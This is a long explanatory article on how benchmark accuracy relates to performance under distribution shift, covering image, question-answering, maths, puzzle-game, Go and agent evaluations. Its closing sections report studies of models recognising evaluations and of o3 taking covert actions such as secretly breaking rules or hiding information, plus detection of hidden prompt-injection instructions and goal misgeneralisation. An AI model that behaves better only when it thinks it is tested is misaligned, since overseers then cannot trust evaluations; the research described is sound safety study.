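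Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They built three versions of the ImageNet test, all with correct labels, that differed in how many workers had selected each image for its class. Models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test when an average of 93% of workers had selected each image, and 11.8 points lower when an average of 73% had. In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) reached a similar conclusion about three newer CIFAR-10 test sets. Most of the drop in accuracy on those sets came from images on which a group of networks divided its predictions among several classes.

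### More than 3,000 models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern under other kinds of change. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's home accuracy against its accuracy elsewhere. They used a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal distribution below x. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The table gives R², the share of the variance in accuracy elsewhere that the fitted line accounts for.

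| Home data | Distant data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
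| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, training for longer, changing the settings or adding in-distribution data moved models along the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy, but not off it. Earlier theory only limited the difference between the two accuracies to some measure of distance between the two distributions. When that distance is large, this limit allows almost any scatter.

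The linear relationship did not always hold. In Camelyon17, models that detected tumours with 95% accuracy in tissue images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures, R² fell to 0.44. The relationship also weakened for the wildlife photographs when they used a different split of the in-distribution data.

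### What people infer from the line

A model can gain benchmark accuracy by relying on a cue that misleads it elsewhere, as the chest drain did on X-rays. If this were common, models with higher benchmark accuracy would often have lower accuracy elsewhere. Instead, the two usually rise together. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that people often conclude from this that such cues are rare in practice.

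In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared training methods on seven multi-source datasets. Carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as methods designed to cope with changed conditions, which fits the view that benchmark accuracy already predicts accuracy elsewhere.

Models with offsetting errors would instead fall below the line and weaken the fit, since the swapped coefficients were almost as accurate as the true ones in distribution but far less accurate out of distribution. An R² of 0.99 is therefore evidence against both faults, at least for that distribution shift and those models.

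### Why the points fall on a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of the line. Each classifier has a single skill s, and the difficulty of the pictures in a test follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

A new test changes μ and σ but not a classifier's skill s, so if each classifier's accuracy on the new test is plotted against its accuracy on the original, all the points lie on one line. However, the disputed point is built into the model, because a classifier with only one skill can't be strong on familiar combinations of inputs and weak on new ones.

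Miller and colleagues give an explanation that can be checked against offsetting errors. They consider two classes of inputs that form normal clouds around opposite centres, and a linear classifier with weights θ. If the centres are at m and −m and the inputs vary with covariance Σ, then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = θ·m / √(θ′Σθ)

Multiplying Σ by a constant rescales this number equally for every classifier, which gives a line. Moving the centres in a random direction barely changes the line, because in a high-dimensional space a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen beforehand.

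A change in how the inputs vary together affects each classifier differently, so the classifiers' accuracies no longer fall on a line. Miller and colleagues tested this with the noisy CIFAR-10 pictures. When they gave the added noise the same covariance as the pictures, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The climate tests that separated carbon dioxide from sea temperature also changed how the inputs vary together, so this theory gives no reason to expect a line there.

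### What the line doesn't cover

A linear relationship between old and new test accuracy can preserve the ranking of models even when their accuracy falls substantially. In Recht and colleagues' study, the best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% on the original test to 72.2% on the new one. The old score alone was not enough to calculate that drop, because the line's slope and intercept were fitted using results from the new test and were different for CIFAR-10.

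A high R² is also little help in comparing models with similar benchmark accuracy. Suppose differences in benchmark accuracy account for a standard deviation of 10 points in the models' accuracy elsewhere, and all other factors add scatter with a standard deviation of 1 point. R² is then 100/101, or about 0.99. Among models so close that benchmark accuracy accounts for a standard deviation of only 1 point, the same scatter gives an R² of 0.5. Underspecification concerns models with nearly equal benchmark scores, so it can occur even when a line fits the full set of models very closely.

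The result also depends on which models are plotted. The table uses the earlier linear example, with true coefficients of 2 and 1. The inputs have a correlation of 0.99 in the benchmark data and −0.99 elsewhere.

| Model's coefficients | Root-mean-square error at home | Root-mean-square error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
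| 1 and 2 | 0.14 | 1.99 |
| 3 and 2 | 1.99 | 0.14 |

A study of only the models in the top three rows would find a perfectly linear relationship between benchmark accuracy and accuracy elsewhere. The other two models don't fit that line, and when they are included, the most accurate model on the benchmark is almost the least accurate elsewhere. Recht and colleagues noticed that the convolutional networks shared many of their errors on CIFAR-10, so real classifiers may be more alike than one would like.

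*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the correlation between benchmark accuracy and accuracy elsewhere can even be negative. Noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the answer, can be enough to cause this.

### Subsets where the line slopes down

Out-of-distribution accuracy is an average over cases. If a better model gains 10 points on a quarter of the cases and loses 1 point on the rest, its overall accuracy rises by 1.75 points even though it does worse on most of them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues built a method called OODSelect to search existing benchmarks for cases where better models do worse.

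They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which distant cases each model got right. For a chosen subset size S, a program gives every case j a weight wⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

correlation(home accuracy, accuracy on the weighted cases) + λ(S − Σ wⱼ)²

The second term keeps the subset's size close to S. The search used 60% of the models, and another 20% were used to choose its settings. The reported correlations come from the remaining 20%, which were not used in the selection.

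For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below. The last column gives the correlation on an equally large set of the cases models most often got wrong. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Distant data | Largest subset | All cases | Subset | Subset, rank correlation | Hardest cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
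| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Objects in another photo collection (VLCS) | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Wildlife at a new camera (Terra Incognita) | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
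| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The X-ray result is the strongest, with both correlations reaching −0.99 for a subset of 30,000 images (42% of the total). For the subset of 55,000, one of the paper's graphs shows −0.60 instead of −0.46. The sketch result is the weakest because the subset is small and the rank correlation is positive. The rank correlation is also positive for hospital 5, so a few extreme models may account for the reversal there.

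Random subsets kept a clearly positive correlation at all but the smallest sizes. The comparison with the hardest cases was meant to show that OODSelect does more than pick out difficult cases. It shows this convincingly for the X-rays, the comments and hospital 4. On VLCS, though, the correlation was −0.23 for the hardest cases and −0.33 for the selected ones, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.16, so the difference could easily be chance.

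A negative correlation also measures how consistently accuracy on a subset falls as benchmark accuracy rises, not how far it falls. The correlation can be near −1 even if the models that do better on the benchmark are only slightly less accurate on the subset.

#### Could the search have found a reversal by chance?

With so many possible subsets, a search will almost certainly find a reversal among the models it uses. Suppose 1,000 models answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. On about half the questions, answering correctly will correlate negatively with home accuracy by chance, though only by about 0.025 on average. Averaging over these 5,000 questions removes most of the noise, so accuracy on them as a group will have a correlation of about −0.87 with home accuracy. A new group of coin-tossing models would show no correlation on the same questions.

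The reversals persisted in held-out models, which the search had never used, so they can't be accidents of this kind. On the X-rays, the result also held when the search and the final check used different families of network designs, although the correlation changed in strength.

The controls don't rule out every explanation. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues held out models but not images, so the results don't show that the next 50,000 X-rays from the same hospital would contain a similar subset. They also didn't find a description that would let someone recognise the selected images in advance. One group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was only slightly more common among the selected X-rays (68%) than overall (61%). For the photographs, captions written by other AI systems did not give consistent descriptions.

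Labels are another possible cause, because the X-ray collections follow different annotation guidelines. A model that has learned its training hospital's guidelines more exactly could lose accuracy wherever the new hospital's differ. The loss would then come from a changed relation between image and label rather than from a misleading cue. In the conference abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write only that the rising line "can be" an artefact of averaging, and their results support that cautious wording.

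They also tried selecting the images furthest from the training data, using distances computed by another neural network. This often gave positive correlations and failed to find the reversals. Vision-language models, which can classify images without training on the home data, had correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected subsets. This doesn't prove they are robust, because for them the home images may be as unfamiliar as the distant ones, or both may have been in their training data.

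### Distant data that reward the same cue

Out-of-distribution accuracy may also rise with in-distribution accuracy because the out-of-distribution data contain no test of whether models rely on misleading cues. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this is true of many popular out-of-distribution benchmarks. It would also explain why training methods designed to improve out-of-distribution accuracy help so little on them.

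Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* uses cows photographed on grass and camels on sand to illustrate the problem. Suppose the animal's shape gives the right answer in 75% of pictures and the background in 85%. If the background is right in 80% of the pictures from a new country, a classifier that uses only the background still beats one that uses only shape. Testing on the new pictures penalises reliance on the background only if the background is right in less than 75% of them.

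*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states more generally that the distant data must reverse or sufficiently weaken the link between cue and answer. It also shows that benchmarks with such a reversal don't have a strong positive correlation between home and distant accuracy.

ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, meets the condition. It has three parts, and the correlation between colour and label in the first two is reversed in the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods did well on the two parts where colour helped and badly on the third. Adding another source in which colour helped did not close the gap, but adding one in which colour was misleading made it much smaller. Clark and colleagues' random carbon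 dioxide runs improved their emulators in a similar way.

However, it would be circular to judge a benchmark good because it shows no line and then conclude that misleading cues are common. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues mention the opposing view that a cue which keeps working across settings isn't spurious. Relying on grass does no harm if someone will only photograph cows on grass. Whether relying on a cue should count as a fault depends on the conditions in which people will use the model.

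### Question-answering datasets compared

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested whether distant datasets can be used to detect known faults. They studied ten language models trained on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are passages in a given text. Earlier research had found that such models use shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. For each of five shortcuts, the team divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, then measured the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

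They then ranked the models by average reliance on shortcuts and, separately, by accuracy on five other question-answering datasets. The Kendall correlation in the table is the share of model pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. The last column gives the average accuracy drop, also on SQuAD questions, for one network design trained separately on each dataset.

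| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking | Drop without shortcuts after training on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 or 0.87 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 or 0.78 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution test) | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

The paper gives two values for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA. A correlation of 0.70 means that 85% of the pairs are in the same order, while 0.09 means about 55%, hardly better than chance. Two of the five distant datasets were therefore much worse at detecting shortcuts than the ordinary held-out test. With only ten models, the small differences among the top four datasets mean little.

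The choice of dataset would have affected which model a developer picked. T5-Large had the highest accuracy on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average drop without shortcuts was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for a version of ELECTRA-Large that tied for first place on the ordinary SQuAD test.

Štefánik and colleagues found that the datasets encourage many of the same shortcuts, so a model can score well on distant questions by using those shortcuts. *Think Twice* (2024) likewise found that methods meant to remove shortcuts raised scores on distant questions without a matching fall in reliance on shortcuts. But a dataset isn't necessarily a poor test for shortcuts just because models trained on it learn them. Scores on TriviaQA agreed best with the shortcut ranking, although the model trained on TriviaQA lost almost five times as much accuracy without shortcuts as the model trained on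 SQuAD. The study by Štefánik and colleagues covers only known shortcuts, in fairly small models that extract answers from a text.

### When a benchmark score is enough

A benchmark score can replace an out-of-distribution test when the only decision is which of two models with clearly different scores to use, and someone has already fitted a line relating benchmark accuracy to accuracy on the new data for similar models and a similar shift in the data. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the model that scored 82.9% on the original test beat one that scored 78.3% by 5.2 points, and the fitted line predicts 5.1. It tied with a model that scored 82.5% on the original, as both scored 72.2% on the new images.

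A benchmark score isn't enough when a user needs to know how accurate a model will be elsewhere or for a particular group of patients. It is also weak evidence about a model trained differently from those on the line, as the pretrained wildlife classifiers showed. It can't replace a test of a response that the in-distribution data never isolated, such as the ACE2-SHiELD emulator's response to a warmer sea.

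Developers can sometimes estimate a model's accuracy in a new setting using inputs from that setting without the correct answers. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) does this by measuring how often pairs of networks give the same answer on the original benchmark and on the new inputs. The estimate is an average over all the new inputs, so it can hide subsets on which generally better models do worse.

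## Language models, game players and agents

Evaluators of language models rarely have a complete record of the training data, so they usually can't work out how unfamiliar a question is. Weather researchers, by contrast, can compare a hot afternoon with every earlier one in ERA5.

Testers therefore try to make their tests differ from the training data, although they can't measure how much they differ. They alter old problems, commission new ones or invent games. Each method relies on a guess about what the training data lack, and that guess can become wrong once developers start collecting similar material.

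### Rewritten and newly written problems

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school word problems on which language models had reached high scores. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Every model they tested became less accurate when the numbers changed. They also added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. Adding a single clause of this kind cut accuracy by up to 65%.

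In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write about 1,200 new problems, similar in difficulty to those in the GSM8K benchmark, without help from language models. Accuracy on this new set, GSM1k, was up to 8% lower than on GSM8K. It tended to drop more for models that assigned a high probability to GSM8K's text, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The most capable models showed little drop.

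The two tests detect different faults. GSM1k imitates GSM8K, much as the rebuilt ImageNet test imitated the original, so it mainly checks whether the old test questions were independent of the training data. A model whose errors cancel on typical school problems could pass it. The kiwi problem is less typical because it includes a number that is part of the story but irrelevant to the calculation. However, part of the drop may come from a sensible reading of an odd question, since a pupil might also assume that a maths problem mentions a detail for a reason.

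At least some newer models no longer show the large drops. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, on 1,000 pairs of original and modified problems from GSM-Symbolic. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points. The modifications turned 1.8% of the answers from right to wrong, so about 0.5% must have gone from wrong to right. Letting the model write and run code made it no more robust. The strongest models of 2026 are unlikely to do worse on changed names and numbers, but this test didn't include them.

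### Problems that have no answer

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered the same 100 problems in seven ways, each at five levels. A language model generated 5,673 candidates, and automatic checks admitted 4,473 of them. Six kinds of change leave the correct answer as it was:

- paraphrases
- typing errors
- changes of layout
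- irrelevant sentences
- extra background text
- contradictory instructions

The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so a model should refuse or point out the fault.

Golsefid tested four models from 2024 and 2025 and defined a collapse as accuracy below 80% of a model's score on the original problems. The two strongest models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never collapsed under the first five kinds of change. GPT-4o mini, an older model, collapsed even at the mildest level of the change that added irrelevant sentences.

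All four models collapsed under contradictory instructions, but the answer key for this test is disputable. The most explicit versions contain a command styled as coming from an administrator, and Golsefid still counts the original answer as correct. Someone who meant the command to replace the task would count that answer as wrong. The test may therefore have changed the relation between question and answer as well as the question.

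The unanswerable problems gave the most uneven results.

| Why the problem has no answer | Share the models recognised |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| It cites fabricated evidence | 78–90% |
| It asks for a value nobody can know yet | 36–74% |
| It involves a fabricated entity | 33–67% |
| Its premise is impossible | 7–8% for three models, 47% for Phi-4-mini |

When a problem had an impossible premise, the models usually did the arithmetic and returned a number. General ability didn't help, since Phi-4-mini was the weakest of the four on the original problems. The instructions asked for a numerical answer, which may have discouraged refusals, but under the same instructions the models declined most questions that lacked information. Another language model graded the refusals, and Golsefid did not check its grades against human judgement.

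These failures also distort the average. Across all kinds of change, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98% on the original problems to 65% at the highest level, which is the level that contains the impossible premises. A developer who mistook this drop for a gradual decline and trained the model on heavier paraphrases would be working on a fault that o4-mini barely had.

More extreme alterations aren't necessarily more useful. According to Golsefid, the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) includes ciphers and reversed text. A model that fails on a cipher may just be bad at deciphering, and its failure would then be weak evidence about its mathematical ability.

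### Games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, infer the goal and rules, and plan a sequence of moves. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 after confirming that people with no prior knowledge could solve all 135 environments.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring rule. For each completed level,

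score = min(1, (human actions / model's actions)²)

The human action count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model scores 25%; if it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count more toward the total. A player can therefore get a low score without failing most of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

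When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model score was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize revised its paper in April and put the best launch score at 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one set of surrounding software and 99.9% with another.

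#### Which part earned the score

A language model needs software called a harness to play a game. The harness shows the model the current state, passes its chosen action to the game and determines how much of the earlier conversation the model receives on the next turn. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model write notes and carry them forward. Its Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and uses compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

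The table gives Astra's scores at each setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text the model generates before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Raising the effort from low to maximum adds 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one in the Provider Adapter. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Nobody can divide the 99.9% score between the model and the harness, because the contribution of each depends on the other. Scores near 100% also leave little room for differences between settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning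 effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with compaction and retained reasoning. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model kept having to work out the game again, so a limitation of the harness looked like a weakness in the model. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support it.

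These differences make it easy to compare scores carelessly. Many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a comparison that changes both the model and the harness. With the Standard harness for both, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol is also not directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, because the first figure is for the public games and the second is for a set that ARC Prize keeps largely hidden. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol itself did better on the public games than on that set.

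#### Memory or built-in answers

A harness can also contain knowledge of the games, in which case a high score reflects the knowledge of the person who wrote it. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness written for a particular environment. It scored 97.1% in that environment and 0% in an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize built a similar harness with as much human knowledge as possible, and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the harness at 95.3% on the public games.

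In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet distinguishes such custom software from general settings that every customer can use, which he accepts as long as testers report them along with the cost. By this standard, Astra's 99.9% is a legitimate result for the model together with its usual memory tools. Built-in solutions are also an unlikely explanation, because the score came from the hidden games.

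ARC Prize found that Astra represented the games as compact symbolic notes on where objects were and which actions had to follow. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize considers this real progress in generalization but doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

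The games may also have become more familiar to models since March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, although there is no evidence that it used the actual ones. ARC Prize attributes the model's lead to better reasoning. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on puzzles of the same genre. This pattern would be expected if Opus 5 had improved more on familiar mechanics than on new combinations, but a single game is weak evidence.

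### Whole datasets held out

When evaluators train a model themselves, they can control how far the test data are from the training data by leaving an entire source out of training. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for dangerous information or instructions hidden in an email that an AI agent will read. Each classifier was a linear model that took a language model's internal activations as input. The data were 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets.

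Fomin measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset supplies both training and test cases, and 0.997 on the datasets' official test sets. Fomin then left out each dataset in turn, training on the others and testing on the one left out. The combined AUC was 0.912, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.4% in ordinary cross-validation to 8.8%.

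| Language model supplying the activations | Ordinary cross-validation | Whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly just by recognising each dataset's style. Another classifier identified a prompt's source 96.6% of the time. This shortcut doesn't fully explain the gaps in accuracy, because large gaps also appeared in datasets with both kinds of prompt. In one dataset where half the prompts were malicious, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set and 69.1% when the classifier was trained without that dataset.

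Pooling may account for part of the drop in AUC. The 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers (Fomin merged two of the datasets). If one classifier gives slightly higher scores to everything, it will misorder pairs of prompts from different datasets even if it ranks its own prompts well. A company that sets one alarm threshold for all incoming prompts would still be affected by such shifts.

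Fomin also tried to remove the dataset signal. Deleting the 16 activation directions that best identified the source dataset lowered overall accuracy on held-out datasets by only 1.75 percentage points. But accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another, so most of the effect cancelled out in the overall figure. Removing 14 individual features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the AUC, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that those features cause the gap.

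Changing the instructions can matter as much as changing the data. Fomin asked one language model to judge the prompts, using four wordings of the request. Depending on the wording, the model detected between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions, and its false alarm rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. As with ARC-AGI-3, a single figure would have reflected both the model and its setup. None of these tests included attackers who adapt to the classifier, so 0.912 does not estimate performance against them.

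### Two goals that training never separated

The same problem affects reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using CoinRun, a game where a character runs and jumps past obstacles. A generator produces endless new levels. In training, each level had a coin at the far right end, and the agent received a reward for reaching the coin.

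Two goals fit this training equally well, collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level. The coin is at the end of every training level, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end give every run the same total. Neither more training levels nor a held-out test on new levels from the same generator can distinguish the two goals.

When the researchers then moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities under new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its trainers didn't intend. One can describe the agent as giving too much weight to the end of the level and too little to the coin. These two errors cancel when the coin is at the end of the level, as the emulator's errors about carbon dioxide and the sea did.

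The agent's movements don't show that the network contains anything like a stated goal, since a simple habit of moving right would explain much of the behaviour. The remedy was similar to the one for the climate emulators. Agents collected the coin far more often in the test when the researchers had placed it randomly in even a few percent of the training levels.

In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem. Neither the training nor the designers had specified whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice shows how the agent generalised but not that it made an error.

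### Opponents that search for weak positions

An evaluator who doesn't know which combinations a system handles badly can train another program to find them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it otherwise played poorly and lost to human amateurs.

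Its most effective method was to let KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then surround it. KataGo treated the group as safe until it was too late to prevent its capture. The method also worked against other strong Go programs, and a human expert could learn it well enough to win without a computer's help.

Full-size Go has no equivalent of chess tablebases, but the rules determine the winner, which provides an independent reference. Only the arrangement of the stones was unusual in these games. Strong opponents rarely steer a game toward such rings, so KataGo's record against those opponents came from positions that hardly ever exposed the fault. As in the chess endgames, more search is of limited help if the network misjudges most of the later positions in the same direction.

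The adversary had learned to seek out the weakness, so the 97% isn't a failure rate for normal play. The researchers fixed the strategy first and then counted all the games, so the figure doesn't reflect the kind of outcome selection that made perfect weather forecasts look biased.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the losing positions, trained it repeatedly against new adversaries, and replaced its network with one of a different design. Some defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries still won roughly 80 to 90% of games against the defended programs, mostly with other versions of the ring. A defence that passes a test made from known failures may have learned to handle only those failures, so a fair check needs an adversary trained after the defence is finished.

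### Models that recognise a test

A language model's input can contain signs that it is being tested. For example, a tidy exam question or an implausibly convenient password in an email may suggest that nobody will act on the answer. If the model behaves differently when such signs are present, tests and everyday use are different distributions, even if the underlying tasks are identical.

Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate r when its input looks like real use and never when it looks like a test. Let t be the share of tests it recognises and f the share of real uses it mistakes for tests. Then

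rate measured in tests = (1 − t) · r

rate in real use = (1 − f) · r

With r = 10%, t = 80% and f = 20%, testers would measure a rate of 2%, while users would experience 8%. If t and f are equal, the two rates are the same. The model's ability to tell testing from real use distorts the result, so a model that treated every situation as a test would distort it less.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models to estimate which came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

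This shows that the models could distinguish tests from real use when asked, but not that they would raise the matter unprompted or act on it. Some of the ability may come from recognizing the style of particular datasets, which also helped Fomin's classifiers. The models date from 2025, so the AUC is a poor guide to current systems.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring the effect on behaviour in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. In its written reasoning, the trained model also referred more often to being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it mentioned a test and more common if it didn't.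 They conclude that the improvement may be partly due to the model recognising the tests. The experiment gives causal evidence that recognition affects behaviour in those scenarios, but it doesn't estimate how often o3 would act covertly in real use, where the incentives and cues are different.

The question remains open for newer models. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Google's safety report for the model as showing much greater awareness of evaluations, with mixed evidence on how much this affected the results.

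## How to design a test that separates offsetting errors

Moving the coin in CoinRun was a good test because it made the two goals the agent might have learned lead to different actions. In general, a test is more informative the more its expected result differs between the possible explanations of the good benchmark score.

Designing a test therefore starts with listing possible explanations for the system's good score. One is usually that the system has learned the right relation. The others are specific guesses about how it could have scored well without learning it, such as by giving carbon dioxide too much weight and the sea too little.

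### Inputs on which rival models disagree

Atkinson and Fedorov turned this idea into a formula in a 1975 paper that Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012), in *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models*, call fundamental. If f and g are two rival models and the noise has standard deviation σ, the evaluator should choose the test cases that make

Δ = Σ [f(case i) − g(case i)]² / σ²

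as large as possible. For linear models this choice also gives the test the most power, as Atkinson and Bogacka (2011), in *Optimum Designs for the Equality of Parameters in Enzyme Inhibition Kinetic Models*, point out. Power is the chance that a test rejects a wrong model.

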